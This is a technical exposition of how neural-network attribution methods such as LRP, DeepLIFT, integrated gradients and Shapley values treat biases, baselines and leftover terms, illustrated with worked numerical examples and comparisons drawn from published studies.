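Most implementations also lose relevance because they add a small constant $\epsilon$, with the same sign as $z_j$, to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. According to *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026), a unit without a bias loses the fraction $\epsilon/(|z_j| + \epsilon)$ of its relevance, and the same fraction is lost when $z_j$ includes a bias. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the neuron gives 4.44 to $x_1$, −2.67 to $x_2$ and 1.78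 to the bias, and 0.44 is lost. As *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) points out, exact conservation therefore requires both a rule without such losses and a network whose biases contribute nothing, for example because it was trained with all of them at zero.

### Variants that return it to the inputs

The simplest way to conserve relevance in a network with biases is the rescaling rule, which leaves $b_j$ out of the denominator. The neuron's inputs then get 5/2 and −3/2 of its relevance, or 10 and −6.

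The two denominators are easy to confuse. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) derives the LRP formula from a more general one that divides by $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the change in a unit's value from a reference point. At $x_0 = 0$ the unit's value is its bias, so the difference is 2 and the inputs should get 10 and −6. The paper's simplified formula instead divides by the whole value, 4, and gives the inputs 5 and −3.

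DynamicLRP has a separate rule for each elementary operation. When a network adds two numbers, the rule divides the relevance of the sum between them in proportion to their absolute values. If one of the numbers is a bias, it still receives some of the relevance, which leaves less for the inputs, and the sign of its share can be wrong. Suppose the inputs contribute 2 and the bias contributes −1. The output is 1, and the rule assigns 2/3 to the inputs and 1/3 to the bias, although the bias lowered the output.

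Another version, the α-β rule, divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions and weights the two groups by α and β, which sum to 1. With α = 1, only positive contributions count. In the neuron, these are 5 from $x_1$ and 2 from the bias, so $x_1$ gets 5/7 of 4, or 2.86, the bias gets 1.14, and $x_2$ gets nothing.

Koenen (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, found that two software packages give different results for this rule even on a model with one input. The input contributed 1 and the bias −0.25, so the model output 0.75. With α = 1, the package innsight gave the input 0.75 and the package innvestigate gave it 1. The input makes the only positive contribution, so it should receive the whole output, as in innsight. Koenen suspects that innvestigate counts the bias among the positive contributions despite its sign, which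 would give 1/(1 − 0.25) × 0.75 = 1.

Bach and colleagues preferred equal division for an older type of image classifier, which counts how often certain small patterns, called visual words, occur in a picture. Each of the $V$ visual words gets $b/V$, where $b$ is the classifier's bias. They also use equal division for a second leftover. A visual word that doesn't occur in the picture can still affect the score, because the classifier compares the picture with training examples in which the word does occur. No part of the picture produced this effect, so they spread it evenly over all the local features in the picture to keep the sum correct.

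### Groups, layers and vectors

Contextual decomposition measures the contribution of a group of inputs, such as a phrase in a sentence. It splits the value of every unit into one part from the group and another from everything else. The two parts have to add up to the unit's value, so the bias must be assigned to one or both of them. The hierarchical version of the method, which merges small groups into larger ones, divides the bias in proportion to the absolute size of what each part adds. If the group is $x_1$ alone, the neuron splits into 6.25 and −2.25.

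This keeps the sum correct for one group and its complement, but not across separate runs. Suppose a third input adds 2 to the neuron, so the output is 6. In a run for $x_1$, the other inputs together add −1, and $x_1$ gets 5/6 of the bias, or 1.67. Runs for the other two inputs give them 0.6 and 1. The three shares add up to 3.27, although the bias is only 2.

In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang and colleagues designed a procedure for whole networks called bias back-propagation. It starts at the output layer and divides that layer's bias among the units that feed it. Each of these units adds its share to the contribution of its own bias and passes the sum down. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are hidden units, and 1 of the 5 that $x_1$ adds comes from its own bias. If the procedure divides the neuron's bias of 2 equally, $x_1$ receives 1 and passes on 1 + 1 = 2.

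When the procedure reaches the input, the shares sum to the contribution of all the biases in the network. Adding gradient times input to these shares gives the whole output. But this requirement fixes only the sum, so in the neuron, shares of 1 and 1 meet it, and so do 5 and −3, which lead to the contributions of 10 and −6 under rescaling.

In a transformer, the quantities to divide are vectors. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split each token's internal vector into one vector per input token and carry these through all the layers to the class logits. They offer two treatments of the biases. NoBias drops them, so the contributions no longer add up to the logits. AbsDot gives token $k$ the share $\omega_k b$ of a bias vector $b$, with the weight

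$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_j |b \cdot z_j|},$$

where $z_k$ is the part of the layer's output that comes from token $k$, computed without the bias. For vectors with a single entry, this is division by absolute size. In the neuron the two products are 10 and 6, so the weights are 5/8 and 3/8.

Modarressi and colleagues reason that the bias most affects vectors that are long and closely aligned with it. Using alignment alone would let a vector with almost no length, such as that of a padding token, take a large share. Because of the absolute value, a vector that points away from the bias gets as much of it as an equally long one that points towards it, which is less intuitive. They acknowledge that other formulas are possible and say that preliminary results supported this one.

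### Position embeddings

Relevance can also stop at a constant outside the layers. A transformer has no built-in way to represent token order, so many models learn a vector for each position and add it to the vector of the token there. Each position's vector is the same for every input, like a bias specific to that position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers lose the relevance of position vectors. If the model adds a position vector $P_i$ to a token vector $E_i$, LRP should divide the relevance of the sum between the two. Reporting only the token's share breaks conservation unless the positions' shares sum to zero. In three sizes of DeiT, a transformer that classifies images, position accounted for 16.75% (Tiny), 22.39% (Small) and 9.22% (Base) of the relevance.

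PA-LRP adds the relevance of each position to the score of the token or image patch at that position. This is less arbitrary than dividing an ordinary bias, because each position vector enters the network at one known place. However, the final scores include only positive relevance, so they don't sum to the output either. The percentages for DeiT appear to come from these scores. If so, they are shares of the positive relevance rather than of the logit.

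Llama and many other language models encode position without position vectors. They rotate the queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention between tokens, by an angle that depends on position. Earlier LRP methods treat the rotation as a constant and pass all the relevance on to the tokens, so none is lost. PA-LRP divides it differently, assigning the rotations half of the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys.

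Bakish and colleagues tested the rankings on film reviews with Llama 2 7B. The score they used is higher when a method ranks the influential words correctly.

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| AttnLRP, the earlier method | 0.779 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 |
| PA-LRP without its positive-only treatment of layers | 0.759 |

The PA-LRP paper concludes from the second row that positional relevance is an important signal that earlier methods missed. But a rotated query or key also depends on the word at that position, so a high "positional" score may reflect the word itself. PA-LRP beats AttnLRP only when it discards negative positional relevance in each layer (last row), which suggests that completeness isn't what improves the ranking.

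The results for images were mixed. When the test removed the least relevant patches first, PA-LRP kept DeiT's predictions more stable at all three sizes, by about 4 points on average for the predicted class. When it removed the most relevant patches first, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons, though by at most 1.2 points.

Bakish and colleagues also construct a two-token model in which the weights applied to the tokens are all zero, so the output comes entirely from a bias and the positions. Standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero. Replacing either token with any other would leave the output unchanged, so zero is the correct score for the tokens' content. Bakish and colleagues call these scores unfaithful, which is true only if a token's score should also cover the effect of its position.

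### Whether dividing the bias helps

Removing inputs from the neuron tests the rules. Without $x_1$, the output falls by 5, from 4 to −1. Without $x_2$, it rises by 3, from 4 to 7. Without either input, it is 2. These results match the list that keeps the bias separate (5, −3 and 2). None of them produces a 6 or a 10, because the extra amounts in those figures come from the rule rather than the neuron.

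The best argument for dividing biases is that a hidden bias's contribution depends on the input. If the neuron has a ReLU, removing $x_1$ switches it off, and the bias's contribution disappears too. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes measured how much information this dependence carries. According to the 2024 review by Wang and colleagues, the bias part of a network's output was enough to classify more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Guessing would get about 1%, since the dataset has 100 classes.

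This is a good reason not to drop the biases, but it doesn't support any of the rules for dividing them. In the ReLU neuron, $x_1$ keeps the bias active while $x_2$ pushes toward turning it off, so this reasoning would favor giving the whole bias to $x_1$. Equal division and division by absolute size both give part of it to $x_2$, and rescaling gives $x_1$ more than the whole bias and $x_2$ a negative amount.

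Defenders can also cite faithfulness tests, which check whether the inputs with high scores matter to the model. Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in texts given to BERT, a transformer that classifies text, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger drop means the scores were better at identifying important tokens. They repeated the test after leaving either the biases or the feed-forward layers out of the attribution.

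| Dataset | Full DecompX | Without biases | Without feed-forward layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.627 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.601 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.453 | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.612 | 0.615 | 0.546 |

Dividing the biases with AbsDot made DecompX's results slightly worse on three datasets and better on one. DecompX easily beat the other methods in the comparison (the best of them scored 0.416 on SST-2), but AbsDot can't be the reason, since DecompX did about as well without the biases.

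The difference should be small because this test, like the pixel-removal test on ResNet-50, uses only the order of the scores. In a single neuron, dividing the bias equally among the inputs never changes that order. Dividing it in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution can change the order only if the bias is larger than all the absolute contributions combined.

Modarressi and colleagues accept that the effect on the test is slight and defend AbsDot on other grounds. In an example from MNLI, the tokens ranked in the same order with and without the biases, but including the biases moved the zero point. They say this shift shows which tokens counted for the predicted class and which counted against it. Without the biases, the marker that separates the two sentences also received a disproportionately large score. The masking test can't check the claim about the marker,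 because it leaves such markers in place.

However, some rules can give an input's contribution the wrong sign. If the neuron's bias were 10 instead of 2, the output would be 12. Equal division would give $x_2$ a contribution of +2, division by absolute size +0.75, and rescaling −18. Removing $x_2$ would still raise the output by 3, so the two positive scores would mislead a reader about whether $x_2$ counted for or against the result.

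One can trace the biases through the network without assigning them to inputs. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* with a method called CAFE, which scores the input features and the biases separately. CAFE also separates positive from negative influences, which matters when they cancel. Consider a unit that computes $\mathrm{relu}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ is chest pain and $x_2$ is pain that worsens with breathing. When both symptoms are present, the unit outputs 0 and gradient-based methods give both a score of zero, although the output would be 0.9 without $x_2$. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in their fully connected networks were involved in conflicts that such methods miss.

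Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE satisfies completeness. Unlike bias back-propagation, CAFE does not require piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. On models trained on seven tabular datasets, its faithfulness was competitive with that of other attribution methods. On artificial models built to contain conflicting features, its scores were the most accurate.

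## The baseline in integrated gradients

Instead of dividing the biases among the inputs, a method can explain only the change in the output from a baseline. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, follows the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The points on this line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and the contribution of input $i$ is

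$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 (\partial_i f)\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, this is the formula that reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases.

The contributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, input $i$ moves at the rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,(\partial_i f)\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

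Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the contributions. The corner in a ReLU doesn't change this result, because the output is continuous there.

The leftover is therefore $f(x')$, which depends on the baseline. For the earlier example network, $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(3x - 1) + 4$, at $x = 1$, a baseline of 0 gives an input contribution of 4 and a leftover of 4, while a baseline of 0.5 gives a contribution of 3 and a leftover of 5. The hidden bias has no entry of its own in either case, unlike in the full gradient.

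An input that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of exactly zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements such as blood sugar. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0, none of the high risk would be attributed to it.

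### DeepLIFT and differences from a reference

DeepLIFT is a faster method based on the same idea. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on a reference input, which is their name for a baseline, and record the value of every unit. They then explain how far each unit is from its reference value. In a linear layer, the bias is part of both values and cancels:

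$$\Delta y = \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big) - \Big(b + \sum_i w_i x'_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

In DeepLIFT, input $i$ of a linear unit contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$. For a nonlinear unit, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example network with a reference of 0, the hidden unit's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so this ratio is 2/3. The contribution of $x$ is 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4, the same as with integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. In Lundberg and Lee's general form, DeepLIFT's constant $\phi_0$ is the output at the reference.

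Taking differences also avoids the jump in gradient times input when a hidden unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input is 10.1, gradient times input attributes 10.1 to the input, but DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 attributes only 0.1, which is the unit's output.

Shrikumar and colleagues write that DeepLIFT "never assigns importance to bias terms", but the biases still influence how it divides credit among the inputs. For example, the networks $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ compute the same function whenever $x_2$ is not negative. At (3, 1) both output 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both output 0. DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. They differ because the bias of −1 enters a unit that both inputs feed in the first network,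 and so affects both contributions, but enters a unit that only $x_1$ feeds in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT for this kind of disagreement. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it uses only the slopes of the function they compute.

### Exchanging the bias and the baseline

Zero often has no special meaning in the data, and changing the bias can make up for moving the zero point. For example, if we subtract 1 from every input to $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 1$, changing the bias from 1 to 6 keeps all the outputs the same.

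| | Original inputs | Inputs shifted by −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 1$ | $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 6$ |
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Gradient times input gives $x_1$ a positive attribution in one version and $x_2$ a negative attribution in the other, although both versions produce the same output for the same case. With a baseline of (−1, −1), integrated gradients recovers the original attributions of 2 × (0 + 1) = 2 for $x_1$ and 3 × (−1 + 1) = 0 for $x_2$.

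The same exchange works in any network whose first layer has biases. If one adds a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtracts $w^\top m$ from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights $w$, the value of every unit stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixel values from 0 to 1 and adjusted its first-layer biases to make a second network for values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

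Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks. The digits are white on black, so zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. With a zero baseline, the background therefore gets no attribution in the first encoding, and fully white strokes get none in the second. The plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the input, gave the same map for both networks. Integrated gradients also gave the same map for both when the baseline was black, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second.

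They then made the black baseline fail too, by adding a picture of a checkered box to every digit and adjusting the biases to compensate. The black baseline uses the image's lowest pixel value everywhere, so it cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. The checkered box appeared in the attributions with both baselines. PatternAttribution avoided the problem by deriving its reference from covariances in the data, which don't change when the same picture is added to every digit.

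Using the black image plus the checkered box as the baseline would have restored the original attributions. The experiment is therefore a problem for fixed rules, such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest value", more than for integrated gradients itself. The average training image passes both tests, because adding a picture to every image adds the same picture to the average. A blurred copy of the input passes the first test but fails the second, since blurring smooths out the checkered pattern.

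### Choosing a baseline for images and measurements

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because its class score is close to zero and it shows no object. A low score alone is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can reduce its "elephant" score to zero, but if the altered photograph is the baseline, the attributions could reflect the microscope as well as the input.

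When the baseline is black, integrated gradients gives no credit to black pixels, even if they belong to the object the network has to recognize. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) show a photograph of black jets in which the method marks the jets as unimportant. They replace the straight line with a curved path that avoids steep regions of the function. A pixel on this path can leave its baseline value and return to it, so it can get credit even if it starts and ends black. Their method beat integrated gradients on both of the measures they used with photographs. Other researchers have kept the straight line and changed the baseline.

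| Baseline | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Zero or black | Gives no credit to black pixels or to measurements of 0 |
| Image as far from the input as possible | Contains much information about the input, so it doesn't represent absence |
| Blurred copy of the input | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbors |
| Random noise | Gives little credit to pixels that happen to match the noise |
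| Average of the data | Gives little credit to values close to the average |

Averaging the attributions over many baselines reduces the influence of any one of them. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, recommend this as a way to avoid a biased choice. The best-known version is expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which draws the baselines from a data distribution $D$:

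$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\Big[(x_i - x'_i)\,(\partial_i f)\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\Big].$$

These contributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Using the average of the data as a single baseline gives a different total. If the example network has two possible baselines, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, where the output is 5. The outputs at 0 and 1 are 4 and 8, which average 6. At $x = 1$, the input therefore contributes 3 with the average baseline but 2 with expected gradients. (Shapley methods face a similar choice of background data.)

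Expected gradients always assigns zero to a feature that has the same value in every training example, however much the network relies on it. More generally, the method explains how an input differs from typical inputs, which may not be what the user wants to know.

The same choice arises for a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a language model's activations with many features, most of them inactive at any one time. About 87% of the feature values were zero, so a baseline of zero would have given most features no contribution. The study instead used the average of 100 training examples. In its linear model, a feature's contribution is $(x_j - b_j)w_j$, where $b_j$ is the average. An inactive feature with an average of 0.2 and a weight of 5 contributes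 −1, so its absence lowers the output compared with an average example.

The right baseline can also depend on the question. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they got sensible results by averaging over shuffled copies of each sequence. Shuffling keeps the number of each letter the same, so if a network only counted letters, every shuffled copy would give the original output and the contributions would sum to zero. This baseline is suited to finding patterns in the order of the letters, but it hides the effect of their counts.

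### Testing which baseline is best

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to rank baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how fast the correct class's score fell. Baselines of training images or random noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them. In another test, they removed a box around the center of each attribution map, and all the baselines did about equally well, but only slightly better than a random map. They concluded that no baseline was clearly best.

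The good result for blurring involves a circularity, because a test that removes pixels has to replace them with something and so needs a baseline itself. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs with the classifier ResNet-50, and found that the ranking changed considerably with the replacement values.

They also prove that this happens in linear models. If the test replaces a pixel with zero, the output changes by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods. If the test instead adds uniform noise to the pixel, the expected change depends only on the weight, so the plain gradient is among the best. A test can therefore favor a method simply because the test and the method use the same baseline.

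A test that starts from an empty image and inserts the most important pixels first gave more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. Among the replacements they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The classifier made confident predictions for most images made only of replacement values, so these baselines were not neutral.

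For their own baseline, they propose constructing an image that makes all the values in the network's second-to-last layer zero. This improved the trade-off. If those values are exactly zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases, so the leftover is those biases.

### Baselines for text

Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because no token value naturally represents absence. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings. They argue that training gives unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero embedding represents unimportance in the limit, but they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input.

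Zero embeddings are still used as baselines. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for words that make Phi-3 language models classify a text as an evaluation rather than as real use. It applies integrated gradients to the difference between the two answers' logits. The prompt also contains instructions, and the study sets their tokens' contributions to zero. The remaining contributions therefore don't generally sum to the change from the baseline, and the leftover includes the instructions' original contributions as well as the baseline output.

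Other studies use real tokens as the baseline. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-text token and describes it as neutral, but this token still carries information, because it marks the end of a text. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token with token 0. Which token that is depends on the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2's, it is an exclamation mark.

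A mask token is easier to justify as a baseline if the model has learned to treat it as missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses one for a model that saw masked tokens throughout its training. It points out that models trained only to predict the next token have no such baseline, since they never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. Even with a mask token, the model has seen only the ends of the path in training. The vectors in between are blends of the mask and word embeddings, and generally don't match the embedding of any token.

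*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers baselines of zero, mask, padding and average embeddings for the RoBERTa model. All four leave the embeddings of the markers at the start and end of a sentence unchanged, so the markers' contributions are always zero. The baseline output includes any effect the markers have at the baseline, and integrated gradients attributes any joint effect of the markers and words to the words.

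The same paper describes a sequential version, which gives each word its own baseline by masking that word and leaving the others in place. Only that word's embedding changes along the path, so by completeness the contributions of its coordinates sum to the original output minus the output with the word masked. Running the model once with the word and once with it masked would give the same total without any gradients. But the totals for all the words don't generally sum to the change in output from masking every word. If either of two words is enough to produce an answer, masking only one changes nothing, so both get zero.

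*LIG* (2026) measures how tokens influence one another within a transformer layer, and one of its baselines is the vector of the token being explained. Under this token baseline, the token's contribution to itself is always zero. *LIG* replaces the zero with the token's contribution under a zero baseline, multiplied by the other tokens' total under the token baseline and divided by their total under the zero baseline. For example, if the others contribute 6 under the zero baseline and 3 under the token baseline, and the token contributes 2 to itself under the zero baseline, the replacement is 2 × 3/6 = 1. But the others' 3 already accounts for the whole change from the token baseline, so the contributions now sum to 4 instead of 3.

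Tests of integrated gradients on language models have given conflicting results. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's answers, found it more reliable than both the plain gradient and the gradient averaged over noisy inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient-based score at the actual prompt with a version that follows the path from zero embeddings. It concluded that integrated gradients "performs poorly for LLMs", because part of the path is unlike anything in the training data. The scores in *Jacobian Scopes* are vector lengths, so they have no sign and need not sum to the change in the output. Both papers compared methods rather than baselines, so they don't show whether a better baseline would solve the problem.

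### The gap from a finite sum

The contributions sum to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$ only if one computes the integral exactly. In practice, programs average the gradient at $m$ points along the line:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m (\partial_i f)\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

This creates a gap between the sum of the contributions and its intended total. The gap is separate from the baseline output, which stays the same however many points one uses. In the example network with a baseline of 0, the contribution of $x = 1$ should be 4.

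| Points | Contribution | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 4.08 | 0.08 |

With one point, the method reduces to gradient times input, which leaves a gap of 2 because it omits the hidden bias's contribution of −2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and adding points if the gap is large. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest judging the gap relative to the size of the output.

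Normalization can make the gap much worse when the baseline is zero. For a vector with a single entry, RMSNorm computes $x/\sqrt{x^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. With $\epsilon$ = 0.000001, the result rises from 0 to 0.995 in the first hundredth of the path from 0 to 1 and then barely changes. The contribution of $x$ should be almost 1, but the formula above with 50 points gives 0.003, because its first point, 1/50, is already past the steep part. Starting the sum at 0 instead gives about 20, because it applies the slope at 0, where the curve is steepest, to a whole step. The error in a full transformer need not be this extreme, since other parts of its computation change more gradually.

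More complicated methods have additional sources of error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows paths based on causal relations between the inputs and reports the gap for each example. Its program has to estimate both the direction of the path and the integral. Expected gradients samples both the baselines and the points, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that its sum converges more slowly than that of integrated gradients.

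Using many baselines can therefore require a lot of computation. *XU-RS* (2026) explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty by averaging over 128 training references. It used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, which took 73,216 gradient evaluations in total. Using 2,048 points for every reference would have taken 262,144.

Some gaps don't shrink with more points. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses methods that weight some parts of the path more than others, which generally breaks completeness. With a weight of $2\alpha$, the example network's input would contribute 5.33 instead of 4, even with an exact integral.

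A small gap also doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions are accurate, because their errors can cancel. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact contributions are 1 and −1. Using only the gradient at the end of the integration path gives 2 and −2, which also sum to the correct total of 0. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) therefore checks both the sum and the individual contributions when it divides the change in an output among 16,384 paths through a network. The gap in the sum was below 1% of the change even with few integration points. With 64 points, each path's contribution differed from its 512-point value by at most 1% of a typical contribution.

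Placing the points better can reduce the error without more gradient evaluations. In the last example, one point in the middle of the path gives exactly 1 and −1. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that midpoints are more accurate for sufficiently smooth functions. They don't help with the sudden change of slope in the ReLU example, where 4 and 10 midpoints again give 4.5 and 4.2.

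One can also avoid the integral, as in ReLU networks without biases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that RelP, a modified gradient times input, satisfies completeness if it halves the gradient wherever two numbers multiply inside a feed-forward unit. For 2 × 3 = 6, halving attributes 3 to each number, whereas Golden's approach freezes one number and attributes all 6 to the other.

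A third approach is to design the network so that a small number of points gives the exact integral. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They replace ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and use only linear operations elsewhere, so the output is a polynomial in the inputs. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so the degree after $L$ blocks is at most $2^L$. The gradient along the path therefore has degree at most $2^L - 1$.

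Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method, uses $m$ points and weights that integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly, so $2^{L-1}$ points are enough. In the four-block networks that Feng and colleagues tested, eight points reduced the gap to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The networks' accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of an ordinary graph network on four datasets and slightly higher on a fifth.

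The number of points doubles with every block, so ten blocks would need 512. The guarantee also excludes networks with ReLU, batch normalization or the softmax in attention, so it doesn't apply to most of the image classifiers and language models discussed so far. The baseline is also just as arbitrary when the integral is exact. Feng and colleagues use a baseline of zero, so a feature with the value zero still gets no credit.

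## The starting value and the shared interactions in Shapley values

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together from their baseline values to their actual ones, while Shapley values are computed by adding components one at a time. The computation uses only the model's outputs, not derivatives, so it also works for models such as decision trees. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In an attribution, the members are the components and the earnings are the network's output.

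The method needs a value function $v$, which gives the output $v(S)$ when only the components in a set $S$ are present. Suppose one starts with no components and adds all $d$ of them in some order. Each addition changes the output, and the Shapley value of component $i$ is the change it makes, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

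Here $N$ is the set of all components. The difference in brackets is the change when $i$ joins the components in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before $i$.

In any one order, the output starts at $v(\emptyset)$ and ends at $v(N)$, so the changes sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Averaging over orders keeps this sum:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

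The Shapley values sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, where $v(N)$ is the actual output, $f(x)$, with every component present. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and it is one of the axioms behind the formula. They usually also assume that $v(\emptyset) = 0$, since a group with no members earns nothing. But a network still has an output when all its components are absent, and this starting value is a leftover term. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP methods report it as the expected output, the model's average output over a background dataset, and don't assign it to any feature.

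*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about images. The components are the question and image tokens, so the starting value is the model's output with all of them removed. If that output already favors one answer, the preference is part of the starting value and no token gets credit for it.

Exact Shapley values require $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of components. KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a linear model to $v$ on a sample of sets. Sarpong and Commey explain that KernelSHAP's weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, so it fixes the constant at $v(\emptyset)$ and makes the contributions sum to $v$ of the full set minus $v(\emptyset)$. FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict Shapley values, shifts its predictions to get the same sum. With integrated gradients, an error in the sum can show that too few points were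 used, but the sum can't reveal poor estimates from KernelSHAP or FastSHAP, because both methods make it correct however poor the individual estimates are.

### A product with a constant

The function $f = x_1 x_2 + 5$ outputs 11 at (2, 3). Suppose an absent input takes its value from a baseline. The table gives the output for each set of present inputs and the resulting Shapley values.

| Baseline | Neither present | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | Both | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
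| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0) | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 6 |

Starting from (0, 0), whichever input comes first adds 0, because the other is still 0. The second then adds 6. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 3. Starting from (1, 0), $x_1$ adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 1.5. $x_2$ adds 3 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, for an average of 4.5.

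The starting value is 5 in every row, and the shares always sum to 6. An unchanged starting value therefore doesn't mean that the shares are stable.

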